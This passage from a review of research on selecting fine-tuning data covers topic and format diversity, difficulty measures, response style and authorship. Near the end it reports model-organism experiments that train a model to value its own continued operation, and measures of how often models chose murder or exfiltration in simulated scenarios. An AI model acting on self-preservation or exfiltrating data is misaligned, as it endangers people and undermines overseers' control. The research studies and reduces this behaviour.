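Across five subset sizes and three tests, selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. Most differences on MMLU and BBH were around a point or less, and random selection did much better on HumanEval at the 5% subset size. The results support coverage as a sensible default for a mixed pool, but its advantage over random selection is modest.

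### Which kinds of diversity have been tested for helpfulness

None of Pandia and colleagues' tests measures helpfulness, because each has an answer key or a program that checks the output. A model could improve on all of them and still give users badly organised advice. The evidence on helpfulness is uneven across the kinds of diversity a developer might want:

| What varies | Tests of helpfulness or instruction following | Other tests |
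|---|---|---|
| Topics | Li and colleagues: small gain from a judge | Pandia and colleagues: mostly answer-key accuracy |
| Task types | Zhang and colleagues: large gain on IFEval | Zhang and colleagues: gain in coding |
| Formats | Zhou and colleagues: large gain in conversations | None |
| Situations | None | Zhang and colleagues: large gain in string rewriting |

Topic diversity has the most evidence, including the work of Li and colleagues. *ALMA* (2024) compares 50,000 random prompts with 50,000 spread more evenly across embedding clusters. The second set gave better results on every alignment benchmark, especially MT-bench and Arena-Hard, probably because it included more of the rare and complex requests that random selection tends to miss. These clusters can mix topic with task type, so the gain may not come from topic diversity alone.

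The evidence on formats is striking but comes from a very small test. LIMA's original 1,000 demonstrations were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 demonstrations of longer conversations and retrained it, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty more single exchanges would hardly have had that effect, so the improvement probably came from adding a format the set had lacked.

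Variety in situations is the least studied kind of diversity for helpfulness, though one line of safety training has added tool definitions (descriptions of software a model can use) to its prompts. The same question about a yellowing basil plant could come up in a chat, in a long document or while a model is managing a garden shop's orders. A developer could test whether this variety matters by training one model on such questions in chats alone and another on the same questions spread over chats and documents, then comparing how the two models answer while managing the shop's orders.

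## Experiments on models: difficulty

In Pandia and colleagues' coverage study, no difficulty score was reliably better than chance at picking examples. Other researchers have variously concluded that hard, easy or intermediate examples work best. They disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently, and partly because the best level of difficulty depends on the number of examples and the model's ability.

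### Ways to measure difficulty

| Measure | How it works | What it can mistake for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of a model's attempts that reach the right answer | An error in the answer key |
| Perplexity | How surprising the model finds the response | An unfamiliar style |
| Solution length | Number of tokens in the response | Wordiness |
| Item response theory | Difficulty estimated from many models' right and wrong answers | An error in the answer key |
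| Instruction-following difficulty | How little the prompt helps the model predict the response | A long, generic or irrelevant response |
| Human judgement | School grade, expert rating or number of steps | Whatever people find hard but models don't |

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability a and each question a difficulty d:

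P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on a question with a difficulty of 1, and a 12% chance if the difficulty is 3. Researchers choose the values of a and d that best fit all the results together, so a question doesn't look easy merely because strong models attempted it. The estimate describes difficulty for models in general, but the same question may be easy for the model being trained.

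Instruction-following difficulty is a ratio of two perplexities:

PPL(response given prompt) / PPL(response alone)

A low ratio means the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. Suppose a reply to the basil question has 20 tokens. Without the prompt, the model's average loss is 3 on the first ten tokens and 1 on the rest. The prompt lowers the average loss on the first ten to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss over the whole reply falls from 2 to 1, so perplexity falls from 7.39 to 2.72, and the ratio is 0.37.

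If the reply had 180 more tokens, each with a loss of 1 with or without the prompt, the prompt would lower the average loss only from 1.1 to 1, a ratio of 0.90. The prompt would help with the same ten tokens as before, but the longer reply would appear much harder. A pancake recipe in answer to the basil question would also have a ratio near or above 1, because the prompt wouldn't help the model predict it.

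*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares this ratio with how much each example helps a model as a demonstration in the prompt. Difficult examples were not reliably more helpful. However, an example that helps little in a prompt might still be useful in fine-tuning.

People and models also find different things hard. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models and found little or no correlation with most human measures of difficulty. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth of its dataset for models, while a college question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest tenth of another.

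The evidence on whether longer answers indicate harder problems is mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that maths problems with longer solutions had lower pass rates. Kordi and colleagues found little or no positive correlation between answer length and difficulty on average, and a negative one in several datasets. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues counted the tokens in full written-out reasoning, while many of the answers in Kordi and colleagues' study are multiple-choice options, which may be longer without the question being harder.

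### The best level depends on the amount of data

Liu and colleagues presented their study at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They first split three datasets into thirds by solution length and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on each third. The maths scores come from Math500, a set of 500 problems, and the science scores from MMLU.

| Dataset | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
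|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000) | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000) | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The medium third of OpenR1-Math has a clear lead, and the hard third of OpenScience is far behind. The other differences are smaller. For example, the easy third of OpenMath beats the medium third by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. Difficulty is relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may contain longer solutions than the medium third of another.

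The researchers then removed either the longest or the shortest 10% of solutions from OpenR1-Math training sets of different sizes. Removing the longest solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest solutions had little benefit for small training sets but helped for larger ones.

For a finer comparison, they sorted OpenMath solutions by length into seven ranges, the shortest under 1,000 tokens and the longest 16,000 to 20,000. From each range they took eight training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights on these sets and averaged the scores on three maths tests.

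For a fixed number of examples, performance rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell. The peak moved towards harder examples as the training set grew. For a fixed difficulty, performance rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, which happened sooner with easy examples than with hard ones. The larger model also benefited from a wider range of difficulty, which somewhat resembles the expertise reversal effect in people.

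Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured difficulty in other ways. With little data, the best examples had a perplexity of about 1.8 to 2.2 under the 1.5-billion-weight model before fine-tuning, and with more data, about 3.3 to 4.1. When they used failure rate, the best range rose from below 25% to between 25% and 50% as the amount of data increased. Experiments with a Llama model and with science questions gave similar results.

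Harder examples are longer, and the extra text could explain some of their advantage in large sets, though not why they do worse in small ones. Models trained on larger sets also received more weight updates. Each model saw its examples once, in batches of 64, which gave about 16 updates for 1,000 examples and 2,000 for 128,000. Perhaps hard examples need more updates rather than more variety. Liu and colleagues answer that the training loss had converged in all their experiments.

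They also ran a more controlled test with computer-generated arithmetic problems, where difficulty is the number of operations needed. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on a single difficulty level, and tested them on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

Fine-tuning on fairly easy problems improved performance on easy tests but worsened it on hard ones. Fine-tuning on very hard problems with too few examples made the model worse at every difficulty level, including on easy problems it could already solve. With more examples, training on hard problems began to improve performance on hard tests. Starting from a stronger model also raised the best difficulty level for training problems.

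### The two gaps

Liu and colleagues explain these results by splitting the error on a test into two gaps. The generalisation gap is how much worse a model does on new examples of the kind it trained on than on the training examples. The extrapolation gap is the further drop in performance when the test examples are of a different kind. Hard examples tend to widen the generalisation gap, because the model has more to learn from each one, but they narrow the extrapolation gap when the test is hard.

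The formal version is a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this kind limit how badly a model can do on new data, given how far training has moved it from its starting point. They treat the weights as random, with one distribution after pretraining, π_pre, and another after fine-tuning, π_train. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + C√[(KL(π_train‖π_pre) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C · TV(D_test, D_train)

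where both losses are averages over π_train and C is the largest possible loss. The square-root term limits the generalisation gap. It grows with KL, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution of weights, and shrinks as n increases. The last term limits the extrapolation gap. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and training distributions give to any set of examples. More examples from the same source don't reduce it.

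Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 1 and δ is 0.05. Learning from the easy set gives a KL of 100 and learning from the hard set gives 400, but the hard set is closer to the test, with a TV of 0.3 instead of 0.4.

| Training set | Generalisation term | Extrapolation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy examples | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 hard examples | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 easy examples | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
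| 100,000 hard examples | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The total is lower for the easy set with 1,000 examples and for the hard set with 100,000. A stronger model needs to change less to learn from hard examples, which lowers KL and makes hard examples worthwhile at a smaller dataset size.

The bound only puts an upper limit on the loss, so a demonstration set with a higher limit could still produce a better model. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound does not imply that harder examples raise KL. The claim that they do is an interpretation, and the arithmetic experiments support it better than the mathematics does.

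The extrapolation term also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues tested on some very hard problems, including those from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If most of a model's users ask simple questions, training only on hard ones would increase the mismatch between training and use.

### Training at one level and testing at another

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether easy examples could replace hard ones. Their question matters because experts are expensive and often make mistakes on hard problems. They used four question-answering datasets, from third-grade science to college-level subjects, and measured

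supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. If the three scores were 57%, 60% and 50%, training on easy examples would recover 7 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on hard ones, or 70%.

In the main experiments with Llama 2 70B, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Most of these experiments put eight or ten examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuning experiments used only 160. Fine-tuning on easy examples gave similar results on three of the datasets but transferred less well to hard problems on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Examples also recovered less of the gap when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science and maths questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the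 gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Easy examples could even be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example cost twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples led to higher accuracy on hard questions more often than spending it on hard examples did. In one test, easy examples also did better when 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones had wrong labels.

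Kordi and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used model results from a public leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of every question with the Rasch model, then divided each dataset into ten equal levels of difficulty.

| Dataset | Questions | Models used to estimate difficulty | Questions per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
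| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

Seven models were fine-tuned on one difficulty level at a time and tested on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes to the point where a model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest questions helped with other easy ones but not with the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. Transfer also varied by model and dataset. On GSM8K, it was moderate for Qwen models and mostly absent for Llama models, and there was almost none on ARC.

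Kordi and colleagues give two main reasons why their results differ from the 2024 results. First, human ratings poorly predict which questions models find hard, so the earlier study's easy sets probably contained questions that were hard for models. Second, ten difficulty levels allow a wider gap in difficulty between training and test questions than two or three do, and Hase and colleagues had also seen transfer weaken as that gap grew.

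The models' starting points probably matter too. Hase and colleagues started mainly from a pretrained model, which can improve a lot from a few examples of how to answer. They argue that it learned more than the format, since trivial examples in the same format worked less well. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, so training had less room to improve them and could more easily make them worse. For example, training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model significantly worse, and the researchers had to replace many of those solutions with correct ones written by models.

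Questions with errors in the answer key would tend to end up in the hardest level, because a capable model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Training on those questions would teach mistakes, which could make transfer from hard to easy questions look worse than it is. The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Easy examples can bring out an ability the model already has, but neither study supports relying on examples of one difficulty level when the requests will cover many.

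### One thousand hard problems

The well-known s1K training set seems to show the value of difficult examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had a Gemini model write its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked topics at random and favoured questions with long reasoning within each topic. The final 1,000 examples covered 50 topics.

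They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and on four alternatives. Yang's dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the results below. The 95% confidence intervals are for the difference from s1K, in percentage points. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | Interval | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
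| 1,000 random | 36.7 | −26.7 to −3.3 | 90.6 | 52.0 | −12.6 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 for diversity only | 26.7 | −40.0 to −10.0 | 91.2 | 54.6 | −10.1 to 5.1 |
| 1,000 longest | 33.3 | −36.7 to 0.0 | 90.4 | 59.6 | −5.1 to 10.1 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13.3 to 20.0 | 92.8 | 58.1 | −6.6 to 8.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | | 93.0 | 57.6 | |

On AIME, s1K clearly beat the random and diversity-only sets, while the comparison with the longest examples is borderline. But the test has only 30 problems, of which the model trained on s1K solved 15 and the one trained on random examples solved 11. The differences on GPQA Diamond could all be due to chance. On MATH-500, even the interval for the random set's difference from s1K, −4.8 to 0.0, doesn't rule out a tie.

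The intervals also don't account for random variation in which 1,000 examples were chosen, since the experiment used only one random set. The results support the combination of criteria on AIME, but they don't show how much difficulty contributed, because no alternative kept the filter for questions the Qwen models couldn't solve while dropping the preference for varied topics.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same scores as training on s1K but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. By Liu and colleagues' account, a set of 1,000 examples should favour easier problems, but a model with 32 billion weights may be able to learn from problems that are too hard for a small one. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the s1K solutions correct, so long reasoning can evidently be useful to train on even when it ends in the wrong answer. This is less likely to be true of the short labels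 in Hase and colleagues' noise experiment.

### Difficulty and open-ended helpfulness

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, science and question answering, where each question has a right answer. Few experiments have varied the difficulty of demonstrations and measured open-ended helpfulness. Kordi and colleagues tried IFEval, but they had fewer than 55 examples per difficulty level, and the models showed no meaningful sign of learning from them.

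*The Harder The Better* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It selects harder demonstrations from Alpaca and tests models trained on them on AlpacaEval and MMLU-Pro. Its selection method beat other ways of choosing the same number of examples. However, Alpaca contains many poor examples, so selecting harder ones may also remove bad ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

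Experiments on preference training suggest the opposite. This training uses pairs of responses to teach a model to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measures difficulty by having a model answer each prompt ten times and averaging the scores from a reward model. Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave worse results on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the same number of easier ones.

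*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports similar harm from difficult examples in four models and two datasets. Leaving them out produced most of the improvement, and sorting the remaining examples from easy to hard added little. The harm was greater in the dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs, so some examples classed as difficult were probably just mislabelled.

These results may not carry over to SFT. If a model answers a hard prompt badly ten times, even the best answer may be poor, and preference training would then reward it. With SFT, a developer can get a good response from an expert or a stronger model. A low average reward may also mean that the request is vague or impossible, in which case the best demonstration might ask a question or explain the problem.

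Difficulty is harder to define for such requests. Researchers can't calculate a pass rate for the basil question, and reply length is an unreliable measure because a longer reply may only be wordier. Some requests are hard because they need specialist knowledge, and others because the user has left out something important, such as how often they water the plant. If a single score rates both kinds as very difficult, it gives a developer little idea of what the model would learn from them.

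## Experiments on models: style and authorship of the responses

Several of those studies used perplexity to measure difficulty, but perplexity also reflects wording. "Water it less" and "Moderate the frequency of irrigation" give the same advice about a basil plant, but the second probably has higher perplexity. Researchers studying style and authorship want to know whether wording matters when the advice is equally good, and whether a model learns more from its own wording than from someone else's.

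### Two elements of style

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) divides style into two elements. Linguistic form covers tone, sentence structure, punctuation, layout and words such as "however". Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content of a response is, given the request. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably offers merge sort or quicksort, while some people suggest Stooge sort, a notoriously slow method. The researchers estimate surprisal from the perplexity of the response given the prompt.

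They started with prompts that people had answered and made two more versions of each response. In one, a chat model rewrote the human response, which changed the form but kept most of the content. In the other, the same model answered the prompt from scratch, which changed both form and content. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version of the responses to 407 of LIMA's prompts. The win rates below are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4, and the spread is the standard deviation.

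| Writer and method | Mean perplexity | Spread of perplexity | Rated helpfulness of the responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.42 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewriting | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 3.64% |
| Llama 2 70B, rewriting | 3.51 | 1.45 | 3.89 | 3.96% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.75 | 3.77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from scratch | 2.51 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 5.67% |
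| Llama 2 70B, from scratch | 2.09 | 0.42 | 3.85 | 6.25% |
| Llama 2 13B, from scratch | 2.06 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 6.22% |

Li and colleagues conclude that when the quality of the responses is similar, a more consistent style produces a better model. However, ranking the seven sets by mean perplexity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the spread of perplexity. The results are therefore equally good evidence that a model learns more from responses with lower perplexity, whether or not they resemble one another.

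Their coding experiment comes closer to isolating form. For 944 Stack Exchange questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites had almost the same mean perplexity as the human answers (1.84 against 1.85) and the same spread, but their sentence length varied only about a fifth as much. CodeLlama 7B solved 29.8% of test problems on the first attempt after training on the rewrites, compared with 26.6% after training on the human answers. With all 10,000 questions, both scores were 31.7%, though training on the rewrites still led to a score about two points higher when the model had ten attempts per problem. A uniform form may matter most when there are few examples.

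Consistency also didn't make up for bad answers. The coding answers that Llama 2 13B wrote from scratch were rated 1.85 for helpfulness, against 3.29 for the human answers, and training on the model's answers was no better than training on the human ones.

### Selecting for a consistent style

SCAR is also the name of a method for choosing demonstrations. It trains a small neural network to give each prompt and response a score R. The network should rank an answer from scratch above a rewrite, and a rewrite above a human response. For every such pair, the loss is

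max(0, α − R(higher-ranked response) + R(lower-ranked response))

If the margin α is 1 and the two responses score 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and training pushes the scores apart until they differ by at least 1. Training uses only pairs in which both responses pass a quality threshold. The trained ranker then scores each example in a new pool, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

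The ranker learned mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, so it favours examples that resemble that model's style. This makes the selected examples consistent with one another, even though the ranker never compares them.

Li and colleagues used the method to select subsets of two public datasets and compared the resulting models with the official releases, which had trained on all the data:

| Training examples | OLMo 7B, win rate on AlpacaEval | StarCoder 15.5B, coding score |
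|---|---|---|
| Full dataset (320,000 and 13,000) | 3.86 | 37.85 |
| 10,000 | 5.37 | 39.69 |
| 5,000 | 5.64 | 40.09 |
| 2,500 | 4.08 | 40.14 |

The smallest OLMo subset is less than 1% of its dataset. This comparison has no random baseline, and the official models may have had different training settings. In experiments that included random selection, SCAR generally did better than both random selection and choosing the responses with the lowest perplexity. This is evidence that perplexity isn't the whole explanation, although choosing by perplexity across a pool also changes which prompts the set contains. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had written every response in the pool, SCAR's advantage over other methods was typically only one to three points.

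### Choosing the longest responses

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that simply selecting the examples with the longest responses could beat more elaborate selection methods. Both fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting models' answers to those of models trained on all 52,000 examples or on the 1,000 with the highest quality ratings. Zhao and colleagues' model also beat one trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%.

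The rule had some real benefit on Alpaca, although the judge may also have rewarded length. To try to rule out that bias, Zhao and colleagues prompted two Mistral models to give answers of similar length, averaging 184 and 197 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long responses. Human raters, told to ignore length, preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements. Shen also reports an average of 49.9 on seven benchmarks that don't require long answers, compared with 47.9 for random selection.

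Length may not have caused that benefit. Shen found that about 70% of the instructions with the longest responses began with "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", so selecting by length had also changed the mix of tasks. Rewriting the responses also had a larger effect than selecting them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, without length control, choosing the longest responses raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 2.74% to 3.16%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote those responses to improve their structure and detail, the win rate rose to 6.00%, although the trained model's answers became slightly shorter.

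The rule was less reliable on other data and models. On Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better responses than Alpaca, Zhao and colleagues got a win rate of 4.09% with the longest responses and 4.32% with the highest-rated ones. With Llama 2 13B, the win rate was 5.64% for LIMA and 4.80% for the longest Alpaca responses.

The SCAR experiments again tested the rule of choosing the longest responses, using length-controlled win rates for open-ended requests. The rule did about as well as SCAR on a mixture of synthetic open-ended data and worse elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that one source in that mixture had consistently longer responses than the others, so selecting for length also selected for that source's style. Selecting for length still did well in Lee and colleagues' maths comparison, though it had the advantage of extra text.

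### Imitating a stronger model

Alpaca's responses came from a proprietary OpenAI model, and in 2023 many developers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT's abilities in a similar way. Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. Human raters and judge models rated the models' answers nearly as highly as ChatGPT's own, but on standard benchmarks the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style much more readily than its factual ability.

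Later experiments show that imitation can improve more than style. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's average on reasoning and factual benchmarks from 53.1% to 56.4% with a rewritten set of 1,000 examples. They suggest that the model learned to use knowledge it already had, and don't claim that it learned new facts from so few examples.

The gains can be much larger when the demonstrations show how to do the tested task. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral 7B chat model on 1,000 school maths problems. Its accuracy on new problems was 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's responses can therefore expect to transfer the stronger model's style, and sometimes its way of working through a problem. Neither result suggests that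 a small set of responses can transfer the stronger model's broad factual knowledge.

### Responses the learner finds probable

Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's solutions worked better than the human ones because they were more familiar to the model being trained. They measure familiarity by the perplexity of a response under that model before training. Responses from other language models had lower perplexity than human ones, perhaps because the models had trained on similar text. Greater detail may not explain the difference, since accuracy fell slightly, to 57.4%, when they had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions that were 57% longer.

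One experiment separated familiarity from content by having GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each question and then paraphrase the answers, producing sets with the same meaning but different perplexity. Two models were trained on these sets and tested on school maths, algebra and common-sense questions. In all 12 comparisons, the lower-perplexity set gave the better result, by 0.1 to 10.7 percentage points.

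This experiment comes closest to testing wording separately from content, but it may be flawed. All six scores for Claude's lower-perplexity set are identical to those for its original answers, so that set probably was the original answers. If so, the experiment compared originals with paraphrases, which could have been less clear as well as less familiar.

In another of their experiments, the model answered each question and GPT-4 corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible, which kept most of the model's own wording. Mistral trained on these corrected answers scored 56.2% on school maths, compared with 59.7% when trained on GPT-4's own answers. It scored 31.4% compared with 30.2% on algebra, and 40.9% compared with 36.5% on a coding test. Overall, the corrected answers worked about as well even though they were about a fifth shorter.

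Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned the idea into a selection rule called GRAPE. For each prompt, it collects responses from several models and keeps the one to which the model being trained gives the highest probability. The prompts stay the same, which avoids a weakness of selecting whole examples by perplexity. The researchers first tested the rule on coding, maths and logic problems, using only responses with correct answers. These are the average scores on coding and maths tests:

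| Model being trained | Most probable responses | All from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest of the models that wrote responses, and a set written entirely by it should have a more consistent style than one that can draw on several models. Yet that set did worse in every case than the responses GRAPE selected. This suggests that fit with the model being trained can matter more than having a single author. The evidence isn't decisive, because all the responses followed a step-by-step format and GRAPE may have taken most of its selections from one or two models.

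The rule also helped with general requests. On about 350,000 prompts from public training data, choosing the most probable response instead of a random one raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from 12.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.6% to 13.6% for Mistral and from 16.1% to 20.0% for Qwen. Fit also helped when the author stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote ten responses to each prompt, and training Mistral on the most probable of the ten gave a win rate of 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for an existing set of Qwen 2.5 72B's responses.

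However, responses can be too probable under the model being trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of itself, its average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 when it was trained on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the solutions. A model also learns little from a response it would have written anyway.

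*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes a compromise. It favours responses whose tokens have a low probability but still rank near the top of the model's list of candidates. The measure divides a token's rank by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, and a lower result is better:

| Token's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
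|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 9.21 | 54 |

The second token in this invented example scores best because the model gave it a low probability but still ranked it among the top candidates. The measure has a mixed record, since the rule based on it came last, with the least text, in Lee and colleagues' maths comparison.

### Stronger models as teachers

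Developers often ask the strongest available model to write their demonstrations. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* by training five base models, of 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on responses written by 20 other models. They kept the prompts the same and averaged each trained model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 with its score on Arena-Hard.

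Responses from larger models were often no better for training than those from smaller models in the same family. Gemma 2 9B's responses worked better than Gemma 2 27B's for almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B's worked better than Llama 3.1 405B's. One of the exceptions was a 4-billion-weight Llama model, which averaged 16.2 when trained on Qwen 2.5 72B's responses and 12.1 when trained on Qwen 2.5 7B's.

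In the same experiment, training on GPT-4's responses gave the lowest average score of the seven sources, 5.7. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge scored GPT-4's responses lower because they were shorter. But GPT-4's length-controlled score was also the lowest, at 6.6% compared with 16.1% for Gemma 2 9B, so length is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The base models tended to learn more from responses written by models in their own family. Gemma 2 2B learned most from the responses of its own instruction-tuned version, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Gemma's instruction-tuned version had been through Google's full training process, while the models that wrote Zhang and colleagues' responses had only been fine-tuned on the same kind of problem. The instruction-tuned Gemma's responses could therefore show the base model new behaviour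 in familiar wording.

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to choose a writer without training on each one's responses. They combine a reward model's rating of the responses with the responses' average loss under the base model, so a high rating counts for less if the responses are unfamiliar to that model. The combined score predicted the results better than almost all the measures they compared it with, including quality, difficulty and length alone.

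### Who rewrites the response

Changing who writes the responses usually changes their content as well as their wording. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reduced this problem by having different models rewrite the same responses. They wanted to teach Qwen3.5-4B either to show concern for animals or to value its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote a first set of responses for each trait. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B then each rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit, which gave an off-model and an on-model version of each set.

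Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled both traits more strongly, while training on Qwen's own rewrites did less damage to its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other rewriting models to find out whether the damage was peculiar to GPT-4.1:

| Rewriter | GPQA accuracy, animal welfare | GPQA accuracy, self-preservation |
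|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (the model being trained) | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% | 57.1–60.4% |

The last row gives one range for both models and both traits. Before training, accuracy was about 73% to 74%. Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than the student model but belongs to a closely related family, and its rewrites did no more damage than the student's own. The damage increased with the rewrites' loss under the student, which fits the idea that unfamiliar wording is the cause. But the rewriters differ in their habits as well as in how similar they are to the student, so four rewriters can't establish this.

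Familiar wording also had a drawback in the animal-welfare score, which was 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 5 after training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites and 2.03 after training on GPT-4.1's. This may be because GPT-4.1 stated the reasons more forcefully. If so, the two sets of rewrites differed in content as well as familiarity, even though they started from the same responses. For self-preservation, the larger Qwen model's rewrites worked about as well as the student's own.

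The damage to other abilities was less clear. On 400 MMLU questions, the off-model and on-model versions gave similar results, and on 400 maths problems both reduced accuracy. A developer teaching a helpful habit would face the same choice of rewriter, but these experiments didn't measure helpfulness.

### Mixing in the model's own ordinary responses

A developer can also train a model on responses it didn't write and protect its abilities through replay, which means adding to the training data the model's own responses to ordinary requests unrelated to the new behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested replay on Qwen3-32B with 9,963 responses by Claude Opus that apply a philosophy of impermanence. Training on these responses should make a model less inclined to protect itself at others' expense. They measured how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (secretly sending data out) in simulated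 scenarios, and averaged the two rates.

| Training | GPQA accuracy | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses only | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own responses about impermanence | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's responses, with replay mixed in | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's responses first, replay afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

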